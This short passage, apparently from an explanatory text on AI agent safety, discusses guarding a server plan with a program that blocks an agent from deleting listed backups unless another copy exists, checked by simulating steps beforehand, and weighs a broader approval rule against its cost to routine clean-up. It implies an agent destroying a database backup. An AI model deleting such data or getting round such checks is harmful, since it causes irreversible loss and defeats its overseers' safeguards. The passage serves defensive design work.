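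For the server plan, a program could block the deletion of any file on a list of backups unless it finds another copy. It could apply this rule before the agent runs anything by simulating the steps, as the program in DESPITE does. But someone would have to put the database backup on the list. A broader rule against emptying any folder without a person's approval would also protect unlisted files, but it would stop every routine clean-up.
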